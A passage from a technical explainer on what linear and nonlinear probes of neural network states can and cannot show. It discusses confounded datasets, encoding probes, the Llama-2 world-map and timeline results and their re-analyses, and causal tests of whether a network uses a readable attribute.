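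Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the original probe detected only format, but their test can't establish that. Every deduction question comes from one collection and every induction question from another, so labeling questions by source is the same as labeling them by kind of reasoning. Removing everything that the source predicts makes the average state the same for all three kinds of reasoning. A linear probe would then drop to about chance even if the model represented deduction and induction differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test that controls only for option count and length to future work.

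The experiment does show that the 100% can't be interpreted, because the data can't separate reasoning from source. The interviews would have the same problem if all the older speakers had been interviewed by telephone and all the younger ones in a studio. No statistical correction could then separate age from sound quality. The researcher would need older and younger speakers in both settings, and could then compute R² within each setting.

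### Predicting the state from its attributes

Even without such a confound, probe scores don't show how much of a state's variance an attribute accounts for. Suppose a state consists of 100 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, and one of them is the speaker's age. A probe for age has an R² of 1, although age accounts for only 1% of the state's variance.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured this second quantity in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the probe. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the state from a list of attributes, and its score is the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They then removed one attribute and refit the probe. The increase in unexplained variance shows what that attribute contributed beyond the others.

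Ordinary probes and encoding probes ranked speaker identity and speech sounds differently in wav2vec2, a speech-processing network. At their best layers, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over categories. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did. The difference between the two methods was larger in a version of wav2vec2 trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline, but removing them from the encoding probe made almost no difference. Removing the speaker's identity left nearly all of the variance in those layers unexplained.

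Reversing the probe, so that attributes predict the states, also helps separate correlated attributes. A probe for grammar might succeed only because it detects words. When Shen and colleagues removed grammatical features and kept the word vectors, the unexplained variance went up in both text and speech models, so grammar explained some variance that the word vectors did not. A similar test on the interviews would predict the states from age, pitch and recording equipment together. If removing age made no difference, the R² of 0.8 could reflect pitch and recording equipment instead.

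Attributes described by more numbers have an advantage in this method. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their measured contribution to about 57% of its original value. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same attribute across models more than rankings of different attributes. They also note that the method is observational, so a large contribution does not show that the network uses the attribute.

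### What a low score leaves open

A linear probe can score zero on an attribute that a state determines exactly. Suppose a state contains two independent features, a and c, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the attribute is their product:

| a | c | y = a × c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe predicts w₁a + w₂c + b. Its mean squared error over the four cases is 1 + w₁² + w₂² + b², which is smallest when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero. The best linear probe therefore always predicts the mean, and its R² is 0. A probe that multiplies the two features has an R² of 1.

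In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe linear probes on a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's color is the product of two ±1 features, its ownership and the color of the player about to move. The color probes scored low because they targeted the attribute in a form that the model's states did not represent linearly. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation need to specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the attribute and the dataset.

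Middling scores can be just as misleading. The survey also covers models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If the seven points are evenly spaced and the days are numbered 0 to 6, the best linear probe for the day number has an R² of only 0.66, even though each point's angle identifies its day exactly.

A probe may also score low because the information is in states it wasn't given. In Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, linear probes predicted a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from one token's state during its reasoning with at most 31.85% accuracy, where chance was 25%. Attention probes, which combine the states of many tokens, reached 87.98%. A researcher with only the first result might have concluded that the states contained almost no information about the final answer.

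The R² of 0.26 for moral judgements likewise measures only how well linear probes recovered the ratings. A nonlinear probe might recover more.

### Simple and expressive probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Any probe's predictions give a lower limit on the mutual information between state and attribute:

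I(Y; state) ≥ uncertainty about Y − the probe's average penalty

A better probe has a smaller penalty, so its limit is closer to the true value. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the states encode grammar or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference in terms of information.

The main argument for simple probes follows from the data-processing inequality. If the states preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data could learn any task that the input allows. Given a network's states for a recorded interview, such a probe could in effect reconstruct the recording and estimate the speaker's age from it, so its success would reveal little about the network. A linear probe can compute much less, so a high score depends more on what the network has done, provided that the same probe does badly on the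 raw input. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth measuring, and they urge researchers to define it more rigorously.

However, a linear probe is an imperfect measure of how easily a network can read an attribute. The network's own layers are nonlinear and may easily combine two features, as in the Othello example. An attribute with a linear R² of zero could therefore still be easy for the network to read.

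The better choice depends on the claim. Evidence that an attribute is missing from a state should include the failure of expressive probes, preferably ones that read several tokens. Evidence that the network made an attribute easier to read should come from running the same probes on the states and on the input. Suppose the interview study found these held-out scores:

| | Raw audio | Model states |
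|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The model makes age much easier to recover with a linear probe. It hardly helps a probe that can do its own processing, because that probe could already estimate age from the sound.

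## An example: reading places and dates from language models

Researchers have run many of these comparisons on one well-known result. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They took their high R² scores as evidence that such models learn something closer to a coherent picture of the world, rather than only a huge collection of superficial statistics. Later papers have re-examined their data, and the results support a narrower interpretation of the scores.

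### The datasets and the scores

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names. The two largest contain 39,585 places around the world, with their latitudes and longitudes, and 37,539 historical figures, with their years of death. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, to avoid testing the model on places it had probably never encountered. They also kept each artist's songs together in either the training data or the test data.

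They ran each name through the model and fitted a ridge probe to the states at every layer. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. These are the held-out scores 60% of the way through the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 |
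| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores for places are averages over latitude and longitude. Neural-network probes did little better, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model and only 0.312 for New York. Adding a question about the location to the input also made little difference, so the probes could read the information without one.

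The places in New York are much closer together, so the low score there doesn't mean that the probe missed by more kilometers. An error of 100 km would hardly affect the world score, but in New York it would be far worse than guessing the middle of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the low score to how obscure many of the places are, since they include individual schools and public housing.

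A single score for the whole world also hides large regional differences. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) fitted the same kind of probe to the world places in models of many sizes. R² rose with model size. Larger models have longer states, which give a probe more weights to fit, but lengthening the states by repeating their contents slightly lowered the scores. The probes did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors also tended to be larger for countries whose names were rarer in the training text. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were less evenly spread across countries.

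### A probe that adds up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a way in which their own probes could succeed without a map in the model. Suppose a state contains a separate feature for each country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can multiply each feature by the country's average latitude and add up the results:

ŷ = (average latitude of France) × (in France) + (average latitude of Kenya) × (in Kenya) + …

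This probe would put every French place at the center of France. The model would represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where each country is from its training labels.

Such a probe can score very highly. Take three countries with equal numbers of places and average latitudes of 10, 30 and 50 degrees. Within each country, the latitudes have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The variance between countries is

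(20² + 0² + 20²)/3 = 266.7

and the variance within countries is 2² = 4. The probe accounts for all of the first and none of the second, so

R² = 1 − 4/270.7 = 0.985

Yet its predictions couldn't show which of two places in the same country is farther north. Its R² within each country is zero, just as R² within each age group was zero for the probe that could only distinguish children from adults.

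The real data have a similar structure. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-analyzed the places and the historical figures, using the original split into training and test sets. About 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries. Barenholtz therefore scored a predictor that was given only each place's true country and predicted the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while a probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 for both. A similar predictor given only the century of each person's death scored 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.78 for the probe.

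These predictors are given the correct country or century for every item, whereas the model has to infer it from a name, so the comparison is not fair. But it shows that the overall R² depends little on information finer than country or century. A probe could score higher than the Llama-2 probe did without any information about where in a country a place lies.

### Accuracy within countries

To measure information about location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, and correlated what remained. The country-average predictor would score 0 on this measure. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and less accurate language model, it was 0.20 and 0.12. No representation meaningfully ordered people by date within centuries, where the highest correlation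 was 0.12.

Even the 0.35 is less useful than it sounds. When Barenholtz replaced each latitude prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences the probe predicted within countries added more error than they removed. The replacement reduced the error by 0.05 of the total variance. The within-country error that remained was 0.04, which is the share of the total variance that lies within countries. The original within-country error was therefore about 0.09, which implies a within-country R² of roughly 1 − 0.09/0.04, or a little below −1. Within countries, the predictions were positively correlated with the true positions but scattered much too widely around them.

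This is partly because of how the probe was fitted. Ridge regression chooses weights that reduce the total error, and nearly all of the variance in the labels is between countries. Barenholtz also removed everything that a linear function of the country could predict from the states, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe's overall R² was close to zero, as expected, but its predictions correlated with the true positions within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2's states therefore contain more information about positions within countries than the original probe's predictions suggest.

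### What word statistics already contain

If a state can produce a high R² by encoding little more than the country, much simpler representations might also score well. Barenholtz tested static word vectors, which are based on which words tend to appear near each other in text. Each name's representation was the average of its words' vectors, and no network processed the name as a whole. R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors.

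Word vectors can reflect location because people write about different places in different words. The vectors for names of eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of western places were closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. A probe can combine many such associations to estimate a place's longitude, even though none of these words refers to a longitude.

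Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account of how this can happen. They assume that the chance of two words i and j appearing together depends on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

P(i) and P(j) are the words' overall frequencies, and C is a function of distance. If years or places are evenly spaced, vectors learned from these statistics vary in waves along the timeline or the map. Long waves separate distant years, and short waves separate neighboring ones. A linear probe can approximate the year by adding the waves together, and in the paper's experiments the approximation improved as the probe used more waves. A readable timeline can therefore arise from how often pairs of words occur together.

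An earlier critique, *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), used an even simpler system, a small untrained network that received noisy coordinates along with many random numbers. A ridge probe on the network's activations roughly predicted the locations of places it had not been fitted on. But Llama-2 receives names rather than coordinates, so the experiment doesn't explain how that model's activations come to predict locations.

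Averaged word vectors have an obvious weakness, which is that they can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors, based on the words and links associated with their articles. This table compares the representations on places and people that have such a vector:

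| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

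The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates, and their R² for year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. But the vectors have two advantages. Someone has already identified the right article for each name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the places dataset. Their scores show that fixed associations can support an R² of about 0.8 once the place or person is known, but not that Llama-2 relies on the same associations.

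Llama-2-7B still beats every static baseline on places, and the gain comes mostly from its processing of the name. Averaging Llama-2's initial vectors, before any layer has changed them, gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at the best layer. Barenholtz finds that most of this improvement comes from assigning places to the right country, which is still an achievement for a model that receives only a name but falls short of a map.

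Barenholtz concludes that accurate predictions for new places and people can't by themselves distinguish an internal model of the world from associations between words. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack such a model, and notes that models larger than Llama-2-7B, the largest in the re-analysis, may represent more than coarse groupings.

### Errors in kilometers

The median error is the distance that half of the predictions fall within. On places, Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large.

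This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can offset many accurate predictions. Suppose one probe misses four places by 500 km and a fifth by 5,000 km, while another misses all five by 2,280 km. The sum of squared errors is about 26 million in both cases, but the median error is 500 km for the first probe and 2,280 km for the second. If the probe on Pythia places most names fairly well and a minority on the wrong continent, it could have the same R² as a probe that is moderately wrong almost everywhere. The median error is a better measure of how well a probe locates a typical place.

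Measuring error in kilometers also avoids a problem with longitude. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, note that ordinary squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line on the globe. If a probe predicts 179° west for a place at 179° east, it is 2° off, but squared error uses a difference of 358°. A degree of longitude also covers less ground near the poles than at the equator. Chen and colleagues fitted some of their probes to minimize distance on a sphere instead, which produced a visibly better map for GPT-Neo, another language model.

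### Holding out whole regions

With a random split, the training set contains places from almost every country in the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes depended on this by training new probes on data that left out an entire country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and centuries.

They scored these probes using proximity error. A place's proximity error is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5. In the 70B model, holding out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164, still much better than random. Holding out the century raised the error for historical figures only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119. Holding out the borough raised the error for New York places from 0.262 to 0.433.

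The probes tended to place a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the center of the data but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents relative positions and that the probe learns to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. If an activation indicates that a place is in western Europe, for instance, a probe could put it near France without having been trained on any places in its country.

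Barenholtz removed that help by holding out each of five continents in turn, then computed a single R² over all the predictions for held-out continents. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Every other representation also scored below zero on both coordinates.

The three-country example shows why the score can fall so far. Suppose the probe has never encountered the country at 50 degrees. The feature for that country was always 0 in training, so the probe has learned no weight for it and predicts the average of the other two countries, 20 degrees. It misses by about 30 degrees. If each country is left out in turn, the average predictions are off by 30, 0 and 30 degrees, and

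R² = 1 − (600 + 4)/270.7 = −1.23

A probe on the same features that gave 0.985 with a random split now predicts much worse than a constant guess. The constant in the formula is the mean of all the test labels, including those from the missing countries, while the probe is trained without those countries.

A similar thing happens when the Americas are left out. Few of the remaining places lie far to the west, and the median error in longitude for American places was 152.5° with Llama-2-7B. The wrap-around problem exaggerates some of these errors. For Oceania, Pythia's median error in longitude was 181°, although no two points on Earth are more than 180° of longitude apart. The wrap-around problem can't explain the negative scores on latitude, which doesn't wrap around.

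The two sets of results are compatible. Leaving out a whole continent removes the neighboring countries that usually stay in the training data when only one country is left out. Proximity error also differs from R² because it compares predictions with one another. It can stay well below 0.5 when the predictions are in roughly the right order, even if they are far enough from their true positions to give a low R².

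The language models had a clearer advantage on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors scored below zero. Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years in the three middle periods, which had training data on both sides, but 337 years in the latest period and 509 in the earliest. A probe on its states seems able to interpolate somewhat between known periods but extrapolate very little beyond them.

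### Changing the predicted date

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that their R² scores could not show whether the model uses the locations and dates. For evidence that it does, they searched for neurons (individual units within a layer) whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

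They then gave the model the title and creator of a work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. They set the neuron to the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tested (a song, a film and a book). For comparison, they repeated the procedure with nine other neurons from the same layer.

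The experiment shows that this neuron can influence a date the model writes, but it tests very little of what the probes seemed to show. It covers three works and no places or historical figures. It changes a single neuron, whereas the probe reads a direction across 4,096 numbers. Forcing the neuron to a chosen value shows what the model does at that value, which may differ from how it normally arrives at a date.

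Another of their experiments suggests that the neuron is not specific to dates. They set it to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, then listed the ten places where the next token became hardest to predict. Only two of those tokens were digits of a year. Most of the others were parts of titles, such as the first word of an album's name.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on places in GPT-Neo. They adjusted the state of each city's name so that a coordinate probe would read a more accurate location from it, and asked the model which country the city was in. Accuracy rose by only 0.0018. When they adjusted the states in the opposite direction, accuracy fell by about 0.50, to nearly zero. They suggest that better coordinates couldn't help much because the model was already near its limit. But 80 steps in the wrong direction may also have damaged other information in the state,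 and the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether this or the loss of the location was responsible. It would be a stronger result if the answer shifted to the country at the new coordinates. They tried this by moving Tokyo's state toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires and reading the country with a separate classifier fitted to GPT-Neo's states. The scores for South American countries rose, but not enough to change the classifier's answer.

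The best evidence for dates comes from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), which reports changing the release dates that Llama-2-7B predicts for 1,400 songs, films and books. Modell fitted a curve through the space of states, rather than a single direction, with a point for each year from 1950 to 2020. Adding the vector for a target year to the state at the end of a title made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the target. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the changes had not simply disrupted it.

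The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, fell sharply after layer 15, and was gone by layer 20. Release dates remained about as readable in the later layers as in the middle ones, so a probe at layer 25 would still produce a high R² from a state whose date no longer affected the answer. By layer 20, the model may already have passed the date on to later tokens, so that changing it at the end of the title made no difference.

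## Why a readable attribute may go unused

The release dates in Llama-2's later layers no longer affected its answers, but the model had used them at earlier layers. A probe can also score highly on an attribute that a network never uses.

### What it means to use an attribute

A model uses an attribute if changing only that attribute's value in the state would change the output in the appropriate way. Suppose a model recommends exercises to the people in the interviews. If it uses age, changing the age in a 30-year-old's state to 70 should produce the exercises it would recommend to a 70-year-old who had otherwise given the same interview. If the output turns into gibberish, the change has probably damaged the state, and the result isn't evidence that the model uses age. If the output stays the same whatever the age, age is causally inert at that point in the network.

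Whether a model uses an attribute depends on the output and on the part of the model. It might use age when it recommends exercises but not when it transcribes the interview, and it might use age at layer 10 but not at layer 30. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that processes images and text, a probe along one vision-language direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15. Changing the states along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's scores did not distinguish that layer from the others.

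### The argument from a high score

The reasoning that leads from a high R² to a claim about use usually goes like this:

1. A probe can predict the attribute from the state.
2. Training builds only what helps a model with its task, so the attribute must help.
3. An attribute can help only if the model uses it.
4. Therefore, the model uses the attribute.

A careful probe study can show that an attribute is readable from a network's activations, but the network may not use that attribute. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and information that doesn't affect those errors can remain in the activations.

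The transcription model could encode the age of the people interviewed without using it. It needs to preserve much of the sound to recognize the words, and this may also preserve information about the speaker's approximate age. The model may instead use something correlated with age, such as pitch. If pitch and age have a correlation of 0.9 in the sample, an age probe gets an R² of 0.81 from a state that contains only pitch. Or the model may have learned to detect age during earlier training on a different task and kept the ability when its developers adapted it for transcription.

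Correlated attributes also complicate tests of use. If the age probe detects pitch instead, changing the state along the probe direction changes the model's representation of pitch, which may change the output even if the model doesn't use age. To find out whether the model uses age or pitch, a researcher needs speakers whose pitch is unusual for their age.

### A network with two numbers

A very small network shows how the argument fails. It receives two unrelated numbers, a and b, and its state has two parts:

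h₁ = a, h₂ = b, output = h₁

A probe for b that puts a weight of 1 on h₂ and 0 on h₁ has an R² of exactly 1. The output for the state (3, 5) is 3. Changing h₂ from 5 to 9, or to any other value, leaves the output at 3.

Training would not remove b from this network. If the task is to output a, the error is (h₁ − a)², which doesn't depend on h₂. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how much the error would change with it. The weights that produce h₂ don't affect the error, so they keep their starting values unless training also penalizes large weights.

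### Training on data where the attribute can't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that the same thing happens in language networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one group on about 70,000 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every pair, so it couldn't help these networks choose an answer. They trained a comparison group on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

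They then fitted probes to predict whether a sentence was in the past or the present tense. These are the accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its states over the words of a sentence, where guessing would score 50%:

| Starting word vectors | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

The probes predicted tense equally well whether or not it could have helped the network with its task. Most of the tense information came from pretrained, general-purpose word vectors, so the probes were largely measuring the results of training on a different task. But even when the word vectors started out random, the probes predicted tense above chance in networks whose task it couldn't help with.

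The software that sorted the sentences by tense made some mistakes, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with strings of letters. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c, which was irrelevant to the task, at a random position in half of the strings. A probe still predicted from the network's states whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance.

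### Swapping a pendulum's energy

These experiments show that a network can carry information its task doesn't require, but they don't test how changing that information affects the output. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this test on networks that predict physical systems. Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle θ and velocity ω and predicts both a moment later. A linear probe on its hidden layer recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00.

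To test whether the network uses energy, they ran an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one input's state with the same part of another's. If s is the original input, s′ is the donor, and û is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

h_new = h(s) + û × (û·h(s′) − û·h(s))

The term in brackets is the difference between the two states along the probe direction. Adding it gives the original state the donor's value in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In the two-number network, the probe direction for b is (0, 1). If the original state is (3, 5) and the donor's is (7, 9), the new state is

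(3, 5) + (0, 1) × (9 − 5) = (3, 9)

and the output stays at 3. A swap along (1, 0), the direction for a, gives (7, 5) and changes the output to 7.

Liao and Cao repeated the swap for many pairs of inputs and recorded how much one number computed from the prediction changed, Δg. They compared this with the difference in energy between donor and original, Δφ, using a score they call the transfer correlation:

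τ = correlation between Δg and Δφ

If the output rises steadily with the donor's energy, τ is close to 1. For the pendulum network's own prediction, τ was −0.01. The network ran for only one step after each swap, so errors could not accumulate from feeding its predictions back in.

The physics suggests why the network could ignore energy. The paper uses time steps of 0.02, so the next state is approximately

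next angle = θ + 0.02ω

next velocity = ω − 0.02 g sin θ

where g is the strength of gravity. The energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, and neither equation needs it. The hidden layer computes many curved functions of θ and ω, and a probe can combine them into an estimate of the energy even if the network's output layer never does.

### Whose use does a trained readout show?

Liao and Cao then kept the hidden layer fixed and trained a new readout on it to predict the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends on energy. The same swaps now gave a τ of +0.97. They conclude that whether a network uses an attribute depends on its training objective, since the states and the probe were identical in both tests.

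However, the +0.97 describes the hidden layer together with the new readout. In the two-number network, someone could add a second output equal to h₂. Swapping h₂ would change that output every time, but the original output would stay the same. The trained readout therefore doesn't show that the original network uses energy for anything. It is useful as a check on the method because it shows that the swaps changed the state in a way a later computation could detect, so the −0.01 can't be explained by an intervention that did nothing.

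τ can also be near zero even when the predictions change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. Two pendulums at the same angle with velocities of 2 and −2 have equal energy. If a network used energy, increasing it for both would raise the first predicted velocity and lower the second. Over many such pairs, the correlation between energy and predicted velocity would be about zero. The turning-point readout can't reveal this problem, because its target rises with energy whichever way the pendulum is moving.

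Liao and Cao state that the energy swap changed the prediction no more than a swap along a random direction did. But they compare slopes, which can cancel in the same way. The average size of the change in the whole prediction would be a better test. The equations of motion make their interpretation plausible, but the published score doesn't establish it.

Swapping a single direction can also miss an attribute that a network stores in several places. In readouts trained to predict energy, τ fell from 0.70 to 0.19 as the hidden layer grew from 16 units to 64, while R² stayed at 0.98. These readouts depended on energy by design, so a low τ along one direction is weak evidence that a network doesn't use an attribute. For the pendulum's next-state prediction, Liao and Cao also swapped sets of 5 and 16 directions, and again the effect was no larger than from swapping random directions.

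The paper's figures also need some caution. Under an alternative analysis that Liao and Cao call conservative, the pendulum readout's τ is 0.17 instead of 0.97, which is still significantly above zero. For the total momentum of two masses joined by a spring, the paper prints a τ of −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere gives about −0.7. Liao and Cao don't interpret the momentum result as evidence that the network uses momentum. Momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities the network outputs, so changing a state along the momentum direction can shift the output directly.

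They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a much larger network with 158 million parameters that other researchers trained to predict the motion of fluids. A probe recovered kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but τ was 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a trained readout. Kinetic energy also depends on squared velocities, so cancellation could have lowered τ for the model's own prediction here too.

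### Is the result trivial?

A skeptic could find this unsurprising. A pendulum's angle and velocity determine its energy, so any network that preserves these inputs also contains the energy, but doesn't need to use it.

This explains the result well, but it supports Liao and Cao's main point. If a network can predict the next state without using energy, an R² of 1.00 for energy is not evidence that the network uses it. The same is true of any attribute that the input determines and a probe can easily compute.

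Liao and Cao reply that their distinction is not trivial, because it has a practical consequence: it predicts which models fail on unfamiliar data. They tested twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. All twelve had an R² of 1.00 for the attribute the task was really about. Six relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy fell to 0.14 on data where it no longer worked. The other six scored 1.00. The difference between the two transfer correlations, one for a trained readout and one for the model's own output, averaged −0.13 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. Across all twelve models, this difference correlated with accuracy at 0.97.

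That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the models form two tight clusters. Any measurement that takes one value in the first cluster and another in the second will correlate with accuracy at close to 1 or −1. The experiment is therefore closer to one comparison between two kinds of model than to twelve independent tests, and it doesn't show that the measure could rank models within either group. It does show that R² can be perfect in models that fail, so an auditor who relied on R² alone would have approved all twelve.

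### When a high score is better evidence

A network does not always encode an attribute that its task doesn't require. Liao and Cao also trained networks on a simulated wave, described by 32 numbers. The R² for energy was only 0.13 in the network that predicted the wave's next state, compared with 0.99 in a network trained on an energy-related target. The paper's summary of results pairs an R² of 0.99 with a τ of 0.00 for the wave's next state, but the 0.99 seems to belong to the energy-trained network. The wave's energy is therefore not an example of a readable but unused attribute.

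The wave result probably differs from the pendulum result because the wave equation is linear. A network can predict the wave's next state with little more than weighted sums, but energy is a sum of squares, which a linear probe can't compute from those sums. The network would have to compute the squares itself, and its task didn't reward doing so.

How much a high R² should change someone's mind depends on how often unused attributes also score highly. In terms of odds,

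odds of use after a high score = odds before × P(high score if used) / P(high score if unused)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model uses an attribute, and that attributes it uses always produce a high score. If unused attributes also produce a high score 90% of the time, a high score raises the probability of use only to 53%. If they produce one 10% of the time, the probability rises to 91%. Energy in the pendulum network resembles the first case, and energy in the wave network resembles the second.

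The best way to estimate that percentage is to train a comparison network on a task that doesn't need the attribute, as Ravichander and colleagues did. This is too expensive for large language models, but baselines from the raw input and from an untrained copy of the model can partly replace it.

Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of their letter-string network from 10 units to 600. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but the smaller networks kept less information about the irrelevant letter c. A high score in a small network is therefore somewhat better evidence of use than the same score in a large one. Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. However, a linear probe can fail on an attribute that the network's next layer could easily compute.

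### Attributes that the task requires

So far, the unused attributes have been ones the network did not need. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied cases in which the attribute was the correct answer itself. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two labels, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with filler text after each, and ended by asking for the first word. The filler repeated the wrong word twelve times to make the task harder.

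With filler passages of 256 tokens, the language model Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word above the other candidates in only about a quarter of trials. Karim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the final layer's state at the point where the model had to answer. On trials where the model named a wrong candidate, the probe identified the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 candidates. The probe scored only 8% at a middle layer.

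The 74% was the highest accuracy across four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt assigned several words in turn to one label and asked for the first, accuracy was 35% with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer. All four results are above chance.

Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. Its presence is well supported, at least in the best setting. It is less certain that the model didn't use it, because the researchers didn't change the correct word in the final state and observe the output. Information about the correct word may have made that word more probable, but still less probable than the repeated word. In that case, the model used the information but gave it too little weight.

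They also define "used information" as the mutual information between the correct answer and the model's choice. This would be high even for a model that relied on some other clue that happened to match the answer, so it doesn't measure use in the counterfactual sense.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) provides another example, from a type of network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, among other tasks. Linear probes could read many relevant variables from the network's states, including information about the puzzles' constraints. But removing the directions the probes had found affected performance about as little as removing random directions, and much less than changing the whole state. The network may not use these variables, or it may use them along directions the probes missed.

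### Whether representing requires use

These results also bear on what researchers mean when they write that a model "represents" something. Liao and Cao write that the pendulum network represents energy and doesn't use it. The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter meaning, under which that description makes little sense. Harding gives three criteria for saying that a network's states represent a property:

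- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it must be possible for a state to represent the property incorrectly.

A successful probe shows only that a state carries information about a property. Harding proposes a counterfactual test for whether the network uses that information. A researcher reduces the information, leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and checks whether the network does worse at its task.

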